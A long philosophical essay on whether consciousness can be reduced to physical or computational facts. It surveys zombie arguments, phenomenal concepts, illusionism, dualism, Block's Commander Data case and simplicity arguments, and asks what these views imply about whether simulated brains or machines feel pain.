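Philosophers use the word *zombie* for a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a conscious person that has no experience. Chalmers thinks a duplicate built in a laboratory would in fact be conscious, but that physics doesn't explain why. He thinks zombies probably can't exist in our world, because laws of nature connect physical states with experiences. For the reasons he gave in the case of Joe, he also expects a functional isomorph made of silicon to be conscious under those laws.

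The argument against materialism concerns worlds whose laws might differ from ours. Let P be all the physical truths about our world and Q a truth about experience, for example that a certain woman is in pain.

1. We can conceive of P being true and Q false.
2. If we can conceive of this, there is a possible world in which P is true and Q is false.
3. If there is such a world, then consciousness is something over and above the physical.

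Conceiving of something, in this sense, means supposing it without running into a contradiction, however long one reflects. The conclusion is that consciousness is non-physical. In Saul Kripke's version, after making all the physical processes in our world, God would have had to do more work to make them conscious.

The step from what we can conceive to what is possible looks doubtful, because people could once conceive that water wasn't H₂O. *Kripke on Mind Body Identity* (2015) recounts that early identity theorists thought such identities were contingent, meaning that they could have been false. Kripke argued that they could not have been false. We can imagine a world whose lakes hold a look-alike liquid, XYZ, and such a world may well be possible, but we would be wrong to call that liquid water.

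Materialists want to say that we misdescribe zombies in the same way. Kripke thought this reply fails, because something can seem like water without being water, but anything that feels exactly like pain *is* pain. If we imagine C-fibres firing in a creature that feels nothing, we can't add that the creature is really in pain and only seems not to be.

Materialists can also deny that anyone really conceives of a zombie. A mathematician may think she can conceive of a counterexample to a theorem because she hasn't seen the proof. Thomas Nagel suggested that we may be like the pre-Socratic philosophers, who could not have understood how matter could be energy. Chalmers replies that a new theory would help only if it let us deduce something other than structure from structure, or went beyond structure altogether. This is a reasonable demand, though we can't be certain what a theory nobody has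 thought of would be like.

None of this gives the engineer a reason to fear that her physical duplicate is a zombie. A computer simulation that felt nothing would not be a zombie either, because a zombie is physically identical to a conscious being, and the simulation would differ physically from a brain. An identity theorist can therefore expect brain simulations to feel nothing and still hold that zombies are impossible.

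### Whether an identity needs explaining

Many materialists accept that we can't deduce experience from physics but deny that this is a problem. In *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap*, Papineau says materialists are claiming identities that only scientific investigation could establish, such as that pain is the firing of C-fibres. We can ask for evidence that an identity holds, as historians can for Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens, but it makes little sense to ask why it holds. Papineau thinks the impression of an explanatory gap comes entirely from an intuition that dualism is true.

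Chalmers answers that we can deduce other identities from more basic truths. An identity between pain and a brain process would not follow from anything more basic, and elsewhere in science only fundamental laws have that status. But calling the connection a law would mean admitting that pain and the brain process are two different things. In his view, materialists who call it an identity are assuming a conclusion they haven't justified.

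Block and Stalnaker (1999), in *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap*, argue that microphysics doesn't entail even ordinary truths about heat or water, so experience isn't a special case. A complete description of what molecules do is compatible with "ghost heat", a non-physical cause that has the same effects as molecular motion. We reject ghost heat because the world is simpler without it, and that preference for simplicity isn't part of the meaning of "heat". If we can't deduce the facts about water from physics, even though nobody doubts that water is physical, then the failure to deduce experience doesn't show that experience is non-physical.

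Chalmers and Jackson reply by extending the list. They add a statement that the world contains nothing beyond what the list requires, which rules out ghost heat. They also add a marker for where and when the thinker is, because the list would otherwise leave open whether she is on a planet with XYZ in its lakes. They add all the truths about experience too, because people may need these to know what counts as hot. They think the extended list does entail that heat is molecular motion. We use simplicity to judge whether the list is true, but not to derive its consequences.

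That is a good answer to the ghost heat example. But even if Block and Stalnaker are right that no such deduction exists, a chemist who knows how H₂O molecules behave has no remaining puzzle about why water is wet, while a neurologist who knows how C-fibres behave still has one about pain. Their argument therefore does more to block the conclusion that experience is non-physical than to solve the puzzle about pain.

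If we knew what makes the firing of C-fibres painful, we could look for it in a computer simulation of the brain. Without that knowledge, as Levine pointed out, we can't tell whether pain is the firing of C-fibres or a broader kind of state, which could also consist of valves opening in a creature with water pipes for nerves.

### Two ways of thinking about one experience

Other materialists try to explain why we would find a gap even if consciousness were entirely physical. They trace the gap, as Foerster puts it, to something special about our concepts of consciousness rather than about consciousness itself. Philosophers call this approach the *phenomenal concept strategy*.

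Brian Loar proposed in 1990 that we think about our own experiences with *recognitional* concepts. A walker who knows no botany may recognise a kind of plant and think of it as "one of those", while a botanist thinks of it by its scientific name. Likewise, we can think of pain as "that feeling" or as the firing of C-fibres. Neither concept contains the other, so we can't reason our way from one to the other, even if both refer to the same thing. On this view, when Mary sees red, she acquires a new way of thinking about a fact she already knew.

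Papineau suggests that phenomenal concepts, which we use to think about what experiences feel like, have the form "the experience: —", in which a present or imagined experience fills the blank. This would explain why a physical description seems to leave pain out. When we think of pain as "that feeling", we have the pain or imagine it, but we can think about C-fibres without doing either.

Chalmers objects that the plant is a poor analogy for pain. The walker recognises the plant by its look, which is different from its biological nature, so it is easy to see how she and the botanist could be thinking of the same plant. Loar says we think of pain without an intermediary like the plant's look, because pain is just how it feels. Chalmers answers that Loar then has no reason to expect "that feeling" and "the firing of C-fibres" to refer to the same thing.

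Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, poses a more general dilemma. If zombies would also have these special concepts, the concepts can't explain how we know about our experiences, since zombies have no experiences to know about. If zombies would lack the concepts, physics can't explain why we have them.

A materialist can accept that zombies, if they were possible, would have the concepts. They would be as puzzled about consciousness as we are, and that puzzlement is what the strategy needs to explain. This won't satisfy Chalmers, who thinks that we know something zombies don't. But if people would find a gap whether or not pain is a brain process, then their finding one is little evidence either way.

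An accurate simulation of Levine's brain would also report being puzzled by the explanatory gap, and that report would be no better evidence of experience than its other reports.

### Illusionism

*Illusionists* think that there is nothing to derive, because qualia don't exist. Dennett defended a view of this kind for decades, and Keith Frankish gave it its current name in 2016. When a man burns his hand, his brain registers the damage, directs his attention to it, and makes him want it to stop. It also represents its own state as having an indescribable inner feel. Illusionists think this representation is mistaken. They conclude that once we have explained everything the brain does, including why the man is so sure about the inner feel, there is nothing left to explain.

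Frankish uses "illusion" broadly, to mean any systematic misrepresentation. This addresses the objection that an illusion is itself an experience, as when a straight stick looks bent in water, because something can misrepresent without having experiences. For example, a map can show a lake that isn't there.

Dennett compared the hard problem with *vitalism*, the old belief that living things contain something more than physical mechanisms. A vitalist might have wrongly insisted that life would remain unexplained even after biologists had explained growth and reproduction. Chalmers replies that vitalists mostly doubted whether physical mechanisms could produce growth and reproduction, and rarely thought that anything else about life needed explaining. He seems right about the history, but his reply shows only that the two puzzles differ. The puzzle about experience might still be a different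 kind of confusion.

The illusionists' best argument against our belief in qualia is that, if physical causes fully explain why people talk about qualia, people would talk about them in the same way whether or not they existed. Chalmers grants that this may remove an observer's reason to believe in other people's qualia. But he thinks each person's own experience is a reason to believe in qualia that doesn't depend on anyone's reports. An illusionist will reply that the judgement that we have such experience is what needs correcting. Most philosophers, including most materialists, find it harder to doubt that pain feels like something than to accept an explanatory gap. Levine, however, thought a materialist could escape the gap only by denying or dissolving the intuition behind it.

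If illusionists are right, neither a woman nor a simulation of her has qualia, so we can ask only whether the simulation has the states that make up human pain, such as the alarm, the wish for it to stop and the mistaken belief that it has an inner feel. That still leaves Searle's question of whether the computer has those states or only numbers that stand for them.

### If experience is something more

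*Property dualists* think that brains have experiential properties as well as physical ones, and that laws of nature connect the two. Some, called interactionists, think that experience affects the physical world. Chalmers mentions the possibility that conscious observation causes the collapse of quantum states, in which one of several possible outcomes becomes actual. If experience influenced the brain in a way like this, a substrate simulation that followed only the ordinary physical laws might eventually behave differently from the original brain, unless the influence was random enough for a random number generator to imitate.

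Epiphenomenalists think experience has no physical effects, so an accurate simulation would behave correctly whether or not it felt anything. They must also accept that pain plays no part in making anyone pull a hand out of a fire. Property dualism doesn't by itself determine which copies of a brain are conscious, because the laws linking experience to the physical world might connect it with functional organisation, as Chalmers thinks, or only with living neurons.

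*Russellian monists* build on Bertrand Russell's point that physicists describe mass and charge by what they do, which leaves open what the things with mass and charge are like in themselves. They suggest that the inner nature of these things might be a simple kind of experience, or something from which experience can arise. Chalmers finds this view attractive but sees a serious difficulty in it, the *combination problem*. Nobody understands how the natures of countless particles could add up to one person's unified experience.

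A physical duplicate would have the same particles in the same arrangement, so a Russellian monist should expect it to be conscious. The electrons in a computer presumably have the same inner nature as those in a brain, so a computer is not ruled out just because it is made of silicon. Whether a simulation would be conscious depends on how these natures combine, which the theory does not explain.

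*Idealists* hold that reality is fundamentally mental, and that matter is how it appears. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, defend a version they call Biological Idealism, in which a living, self-maintaining body is the necessary physical sign of a conscious subject. They conclude that an AI system can at best be a "functional mimic", and the same reasoning would apply to a simulated brain.

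They argue that the hard problem disappears if mind doesn't have to emerge from matter. This leaves open why a metabolising body should mark out a subject when a computer doesn't, and they list the formation of biological individuals as the main challenge for their view. They also define consciousness more broadly than usual, so that a patient under anaesthetic experiences losing a toe while feeling nothing. They haven't ruled out that a machine without this kind of experience could still feel something, though they would not call that consciousness.

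| Position | Can we deduce experience from physical or functional facts? | Physical duplicate | Computer simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity theory, if identities need no explanation | No | Conscious | Not conscious, unless the relevant physical process also occurs in the computer |
| Functionalism, if identities need no explanation | No | Conscious | Conscious if the computer really has the right organisation |
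| Illusionism | There are no qualia to deduce | Has the same states and the same illusion as the original | The same, if the computer really has those states |
| Property dualism | No | Conscious, given the actual laws | Depends on the laws; conscious, on Chalmers's version, if they share the brain's fine-grained organisation |
| Russellian monism | Not from structure and dynamics alone | Conscious | Depends on how the natures of particles combine |
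| Biological Idealism | No, because experience is fundamental | Conscious if alive | Not conscious |

A person's view of reduction is therefore a poor guide to what they expect of a simulation. In *Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness*, McLean assumes materialism, which he takes to mean that a correct theory would map any physical system's observable properties to its experiences, if it has any. Chalmers's dualism also fits that description, since laws connecting organisation with experience would provide such a map. McLean's confidence in computational functionalism has fallen from about 80% to about 30%, so he is now more sceptical about simulated brains than Chalmers is, despite being a materialist.

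## How a reductionist could choose between matter and process

If reductionists are right that a burn hurts because of some physical or functional property of the brain, we need to know which property it is before we can say whether a simulated burn hurts. Papineau argues in *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?* that we can't find this out by studying people.

Researchers can ask people when they are in pain, and look for something in the brain that is present whenever they say yes and absent whenever they say no. This rules out many candidates. Activity that occurs only during stabbing pains can't be pain itself, because people also report aches. Some patients who take morphine say that they still feel the pain but no longer mind it, so minding it can't be essential either. (That is awkward for the crude functional definition of pain, which included a wish for it to stop.)

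Suppose researchers find an electrochemical process in neurons, P, that matches people's reports perfectly. P carries out some pattern of causes, S. Whenever a person's brain has P, it also has S, so S matches the reports just as well. To separate them, we need a case in which only one is present.

| Case | P | S | What it says |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person with a burnt hand | Present | Present | "It hurts" |
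| A person with an unhurt hand | Absent | Absent | "It doesn't hurt" |
| A silicon copy with a burnt hand | Absent | Present | "It hurts" |

A simulation that reproduces the brain's physical details also reproduces its process, because those details determine the process. Only a silicon copy, which has the process without the brain's matter, could show which of the two consciousness reduces to. But like Chalmers's isomorphs, the copy will report pain whether or not it feels any, so its reports can't settle the question.

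Papineau thinks we can trust other people's reports because other people share both properties, P and S, with us. He imagines finding out that pain in men and women involves different arrangements of neurons that perform the same computation. Women could still trust one another's reports, but they couldn't use men's reports to find out whether the difference in neurons matters. This seems too cautious, since men and women would still have neurons, ion channels and ancestors in common, and pain might be one of the broader physical properties they share. But these broader properties are then further candidates for what pain is. P and S are two points on a scale that runs from exact chemistry, through firing, to abstract computation, and human reports are consistent with many points on it.

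History is another candidate. Some philosophers, including Fred Dretske, think that what an experience is like depends on what it represents, and that representing something requires the right past interactions with the world. A molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a woman that formed by chance in a swamp would have no such past. A reductionist who holds this view can therefore doubt that the duplicate has her experiences, although identity theorists and most functionalists assume that it does. Questioning the duplicate would not settle the disagreement, because it would answer as she would.

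### Commander Data

Block (2002), in *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, presented the tie as a difficulty for reductionists like himself, who think that experience is real, that no functional definition captures it, and that it probably has a scientific nature. The "hard problem" is to close the explanatory gap, whereas his harder problem is about other minds. If we met a creature that worked as we do but was made of something else, what could justify us in thinking it was conscious, or that it wasn't?

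Block's example is Commander Data, an android from *Star Trek*. Block stipulates that Data's states have all the causes and effects that common sense knows about, such as injuries making him groan. Data need not match us in the details that only psychologists know, so he is a much looser copy than the isomorphs in Chalmers's replacement argument. The only physical properties that his control mechanisms share with ours are ones that our brains also share with toasters.

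Data's behaviour gives us a reason to think he is conscious, but Block thinks that learning more could cancel such a reason. Suppose we opened up a different android and found that its "pain" was the same kind of neural activity that regulates the pituitary gland in us, which we don't feel. We would then be less confident that the android was in pain, even though its states still played all the right roles. We can't make this kind of comparison with Data, because we can't find a process in him that is conscious in us, or one that is unconscious in us.

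Block argues that even if pain makes us groan, we can't infer that pain makes Data groan. One might reply that the same effects should have the same causes, but Block points out that an electronic computer and a hydraulic one can run the same program. Fluid produces the hydraulic computer's output, yet we can't infer that the electronic computer contains fluid.

Another suggestion is to check whether Data obeys the laws of human experience. Psychologists have found that people's judgements of how intense a stimulus feels follow a power law:

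perceived intensity = k × (stimulus intensity)ᵃ,

where the exponent *a* is different for different senses. If *a* were 0.5 for brightness, a light four times as strong would look twice as bright. Suppose Data's judgements don't follow any such law. Perhaps he has no experiences, or perhaps the law describes neurons rather than experience. To decide between these explanations, we would already have to know whether Data is conscious.

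If Data is conscious, a reductionist can explain this in two ways. One is to say that pain is a *disjunctive* property, that of having either our neural process or Data's electronic one. The other is to say that pain is the role common sense describes, which Data shares with us. Block thinks either claim could be true, but that we could never have good grounds to believe it.

His reason is that we accept identities because they explain things. If freezing is the formation of a lattice of H₂O molecules, we can explain why ice floats, since the lattice is more open than liquid water. Molten glass also hardens, but without forming a lattice. We could define freezing as "either lattice formation or whatever happens in glass", but we prefer to say that these are two different processes, because lumping them together explains nothing. By the same standard, we should say that people and Data have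 different states. That might be acceptable for thinking, because there could be separate sciences of human and android thought. It is harder to accept for pain. If Data's pain feels like ours, the similarity is real, and defining pain as "either the human state or Data's state" doesn't explain it.

The claim that pain is a common-sense role has a different weakness. The role might help to explain why pain makes people groan, but it wouldn't explain effects of pain that common sense had overlooked. If psychologists discovered that pain makes sounds seem higher in pitch, for example, we would need a separate explanation.

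This objection applies to Data because he shares so little with us. A functionalist could instead identify pain with its full role, including its effect on pitch. Block rejects this because it would rule Data out from the start. But it wouldn't rule out an accurate brain simulation, which would hear the higher pitch if the original did (assuming it hears at all). The harder problem is therefore somewhat easier for detailed copies of brains than for androids. P and S are still tied, though, because both explain the groans and the pitch.

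Block argues that the only reductionism we could have reason to accept identifies consciousness with a deep physical property that all conscious beings share, and that the android Data has no such property. Yet he doesn't conclude that Data feels nothing, because he sets the alternatives aside only for lack of any apparent way to know that they are true, which isn't evidence that they are false. Data could likewise say that he doesn't know how to find out whether humans are conscious.

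Brian McLaughlin objected that we already let biology outweigh function. We are confident that babies and paralysed people with Alzheimer's disease have feelings, although they function very differently from healthy adults. Yet few of us would believe that a robot had feelings if it behaved just like a baby. These examples show that shared biology can support our confidence when much of the usual functioning is missing. But simple machinery is enough to make a robot behave like a baby, so the examples don't show that full human functioning would count for little without the biology.

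### Whether the question has an answer

Both P and S fit everything people report. Papineau thinks our concept of pain is too vague for there to be a fact about whether the silicon copy feels pain, so he doesn't think such a fact is hidden from us.

Papineau borrows an example about an Arctic community with a word for the whale oil it used every day. Traders then introduced a petroleum product that looked the same and burned just as well. The word applied to the new product if it meant anything with that appearance and use, but not if it meant a substance with a certain chemistry. Nobody had needed to choose between these meanings before, because the chemistry had always gone with the appearance and use, and people's past use of the word didn't settle which they meant. Papineau thinks "pain" is in the same position. We learned to apply the concept to human beings, in whom P and S always occur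 together, so nothing has tied it to one rather than the other.

The whale oil case differs from Mogensen's suggestion that Joe might be a borderline case partway through his surgery. In Joe's case, it is vague how much brain activity is enough, just as it is vague how many hairs a man can have and still be bald. In the whale oil case, it is unclear what kind of thing the word refers to.

A word isn't vague just because two properties always go together. An identity theorist could say that "pain" referred to P all along, just as "water" referred to H₂O before anyone knew any chemistry. But Kripke's contrast between pain and water applies here too. If a creature without P had a state that felt exactly like pain, most of us would still call it pain.

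Block uses this point against the comparison with oil. People can settle the doubt about oil by agreeing to use a new term, "oily stuff", for anything that looks and burns like whale oil, which would include the petroleum product. But if we decided to use "conscious" only for creatures with neurons, we could still ask whether Data's states feel the way ours do. He compares this to inventing the word "Tuesdayconsciousness" for the consciousness people have on Tuesdays, which wouldn't stop anyone from asking whether consciousness felt different on Thursdays.

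Papineau accepts that the question seems to remain, but he attributes this to the same dualist intuition that he blames for the explanatory gap. If a member of the community knows the chemistry, origin, look and use of the new product and still wonders whether it is *really* whale oil, she must be imagining some further ingredient. In his view, a materialist makes the same mistake if she knows everything physical and functional about the silicon copy and still wonders whether it is really in pain.

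Most people will object that pain is either felt or not. Papineau replies that the copy is in a definite state, but our concepts don't settle whether that state is enough like ours to count as pain, or even as consciousness. He lists cats, fish, slugs, plants, stones and silicon people as having different "modes of being", and sees no reason to expect the phrase "something it is like" to divide them sharply.

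A woman whose surgeons are about to replace the circuits that produce her pain with silicon ones might ask whether her next burn will hurt. If they told her that the answer depended on how people decide to use a word, she would think they had misunderstood her. But her certainty that a burn must either hurt or not comes from burns she has already had, and P and S were both present in all of those. Her certainty shows that the concept of pain is sharp in ordinary human cases, but it is weaker evidence that the concept stays sharp when only one of P and S is present.

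A dualist can easily explain why her question has a definite answer, since dualists think pain is a further property. Reductionists who also think it has a definite answer have to say what makes "pain" refer to P rather than S, or to S rather than P.

Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, also thinks there is nothing further to discover. He compares asking whether a digital mind is conscious to asking whether a flat rock is a table when people picnic on it. We can know all about the rock's shape and use and still disagree about whether to call it a table. Someone might try to define "pain" by focusing on a toothache and thinking "*this* is what I mean". Tomasik says that method would work for an electron because all electrons are exactly alike, but no two minds are, so we have to decide which similarities to the toothache count.

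Tomasik chooses between matter and process on moral grounds. One of his definitions is that a physical process is a conscious emotion if it is the kind he cares about morally. He allows other definitions, and once one is chosen, whether a particular machine meets it is a factual question. He also insists that suffering is no less important for being a matter of classification, just as knowing what molecules ice cream contains doesn't make it taste worse.

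Michael Johnson objects that this view gives people no way to settle their disagreements. Tomasik believes that a great many animals suffer, whereas Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also thinks of minds as computations, has argued that they don't. If consciousness is partly a matter of definition, they could agree about everything that happens in a pig's brain and still have no further fact to settle whether the pig suffers. Tomasik replies that people also argue usefully about justice, by testing definitions against their sympathies and their principles.

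His moral definition has another problem. We normally think an animal's suffering is a *reason* to care about it. But if "suffering" means a process we care about, learning that a simulated brain suffers can't give us a reason to start caring, because we would have to decide whether to care before we could call it suffering.

### Evidence from other species

Reductionists who think the question has an answer can look for animals in which one of P and S occurs without the other. Putnam's octopus was supposed to be such an animal, since it might be in pain without the physical state that accompanies pain in people.

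But we believe the octopus is in pain partly because it guards its wounds and avoids what injured it, which is evidence about the role its states play. Someone who thinks pain depends on human neurochemistry can accept this evidence and still deny that the octopus feels pain. So the argument works only for people who already treat function as a good guide to pain in creatures unlike us. Most of us reasonably do, but the octopus isn't our reason for doing so.

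William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale questioned in 1999 whether the mental states of real animals and people are ever multiply realised. In supposed examples, they found small differences in function as well as in the brain. For example, most people use the left half of the brain for language. Block explains in discussing their paper that people who lack that half can still learn to speak well but have more trouble with difficult grammar. Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro argued in a 2016 book that true cases of multiple realisation are rarer than philosophers had assumed.

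Part of the disagreement is over how different two mechanisms have to be to count as different realisations of the same thing. A clock with brass gears and a clock with steel gears keep time in the same way, so they probably don't count. A quartz clock is a better candidate for a second realisation because it works differently. Two brains that differ only in the shape of some proteins may be more like the brass and steel clocks.

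If physical differences between brains always bring functional differences, identity theorists can say that an octopus has a slightly different kind of pain as well as a different kind of brain. Block replies that this doesn't save the narrow theory, because if an octopus feels any kind of pain without P, then pain in general isn't P. The useful question is whether octopus pain resembles ours because of a physical property we share, such as having neurons that signal by moving ions.

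The same findings limit what functionalists can learn from animals. Functionalists need an animal that has exactly the human pattern S but lacks every plausible version of P, and no such animal seems to have evolved.

### The argument from simplicity

When two theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Smart used this preference to defend reduction in general. A writer known as cube_flipper has used it more recently to favour matter over process, in an argument that Abram Demski set out and answered in *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?*

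"SI" stands for *Solomonoff induction*, an idealised method of prediction that treats every hypothesis as a computer program. Before any evidence comes in, a program K bits long gets a weight proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, as *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains, so shorter programs start with more weight. Programs that make wrong predictions then drop out. No real computer could carry out the whole procedure, but many people regard it as a standard for good reasoning.

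According to the argument, a program that predicts your experiences needs three parts:

1. a complete physical model of the world;
2. a rule that takes a region of space and time and gives the experiences there, which Demski calls a *phenomenal bridge*;
3. a pointer to the region that you occupy.

Rival theories of consciousness can share the physics and the pointer and differ only in the bridge. If experience is a pattern in the electromagnetic field, the bridge can read the field directly from the physical model, but if experience is a computation, the bridge must first identify which computation is taking place. For a brain simulation on a laptop, it would have to get from voltages to bits, from bits to numbers and from numbers to simulated neurons before it could derive anything about experience. Each step seems to make the program longer.

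Small differences in length matter a great deal. If the field theory's program is K bits long and the computational one is K + n, the ratio of their weights is

2⁻ᴷ / 2⁻⁽ᴷ⁺ⁿ⁾ = 2ⁿ.

| Extra bits (n) | The longer theory's weight is divided by |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

A hundred bits is about as much as a computer uses to store a dozen letters. To offset a hundred-bit disadvantage, the evidence would have to be 10³⁰ times as probable on the computational theory as on the field theory. But so far both theories fit our experience equally well, so their starting weights would decide between them.

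Demski is inclined towards computationalism, but he resists the claim that the computational bridge must be longer. He suspects that there is a simple general theory of implementation that we could use to work out what any physical system is computing. The bridge could then contain that theory instead of a description of each layer of software. This is a good reply, because a short rule can take a lot of work to apply. Predicting the moon's position takes many pages, even though the law of gravity fits on one line.

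But nobody has such a theory. Chalmers's requirements and Kanai and Ma's conditions are attempts at one, but neither specifies which level of detail to use. Demski adds that the right definition might be uncomputable, which would make it infinitely complex by the standards of Solomonoff induction. Even a short theory would have to compete with a bridge that reads the physics directly, and he finds it hard to believe that the theory would be even shorter.

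But the field theory may look short only because it is unfinished. "Experience is the electromagnetic field" takes few bits, but the program has to predict *your* experience, such as a red patch on the left and a dull headache, so it needs a rule for which patterns in the field are red and which are aches. A commenter on Demski's article argued that we couldn't write this rule without working out what each physical state does for the person who has it, which would bring function back in. "Experience is computation" is as short and as incomplete. Since nobody has written out either bridge in full, nobody knows how large n is, or even which theory has the extra bits.

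The lengths also depend on the programming language. Suppose that in a language with built-in commands for measuring fields, the field theory's bridge takes 200 bits and the computational theory's takes 230. This favours the field theory by a factor of 2³⁰, or about a billion to one. In a language with a built-in command for recognising computations, the lengths might be 210 and 190 bits, which favours the computational theory by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million to one.

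In most of science the choice of language doesn't matter much. A program in one general-purpose language can run in another if we add a translator, so changing languages can lengthen it only by a fixed number of bits, which enough data will outweigh. But if P and S fit every observation equally well, the data will never outweigh the choice of language. Someone who writes the laws of nature in terms of fields will find the field theory simpler, and someone who thinks in programs will find the computational theory simpler.

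Demski considers an experiment that wouldn't supply the missing data. Surgeons alter a man's brain so that its electromagnetic field changes but its computation doesn't. Demski expects the man's experience to stay the same, while cube_flipper expects it to change. The man would report no difference in either case, like the subject of Chalmers's switch experiment, and a supporter of the field theory could say that the surgery had misled him.

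Another reader imagined a person who keeps moving from one material to another while running the same program. A physicalist would seem to need a new bridge for each material, while a computationalist would need only one. Needing only one bridge is an advantage only if the person's experience stays the same, and a physicalist will say it changes.

### Which computations, and which physical events

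Johnson, whose work influenced cube_flipper's argument, has also challenged computationalists with a set of questions. The questions are fair, but most are just as hard for a theory that ties experience to the electromagnetic field.

| Question | If experience is computation | If experience is the electromagnetic field |
|---|---|---|
| How do we list what is present in a system? | We need an agreed theory of implementation | We measure the field at each point |
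| How do we show that something is absent? | We have to rule out every acceptable mapping | We measure again, though some field is present almost everywhere |
| What makes some cases count towards experience and not others? | Disputed | Disputed, since toasters and anaesthetised brains have fields too |
| Which case goes with which experience? | Nobody knows | Nobody knows |
| When are two systems equivalent, whoever is observing them? | When they share an organisation, at some level of detail | When they share a pattern, to some degree of precision |

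The field theory does better on the first question. Physicists can agree about the strength of a field without asking what anyone uses it for, whereas it is hard to say what a system computes, as the examples of the rock and the wall showed. But two observers moving relative to each other will measure different electric and magnetic fields around the same brain, so the theory has to be about features of the field that they agree on.

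cube_flipper holds that everything physical is conscious to some degree. This avoids the need to draw a line between brains and toasters, but it doesn't explain why a woman's experience includes her headache and not the field of the lamp beside her, when that field has no sharp edge at her skull.

Identity theorists, who hold that conscious states are states of neurons, also need a principle for telling which physical differences matter. Suppose someone replaced every carbon atom in a man's brain with carbon-13, a slightly heavier kind that takes part in nearly the same chemical reactions. If his neurons went on working normally, few identity theorists would expect his pains to disappear. So they too think that some physical differences don't matter. If they say that a difference matters only when it changes how the cells affect one another, they have become functionalists. They could instead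 require the chemistry to stay the same, but then they need a reason other than that every brain we know to be conscious has that chemistry.
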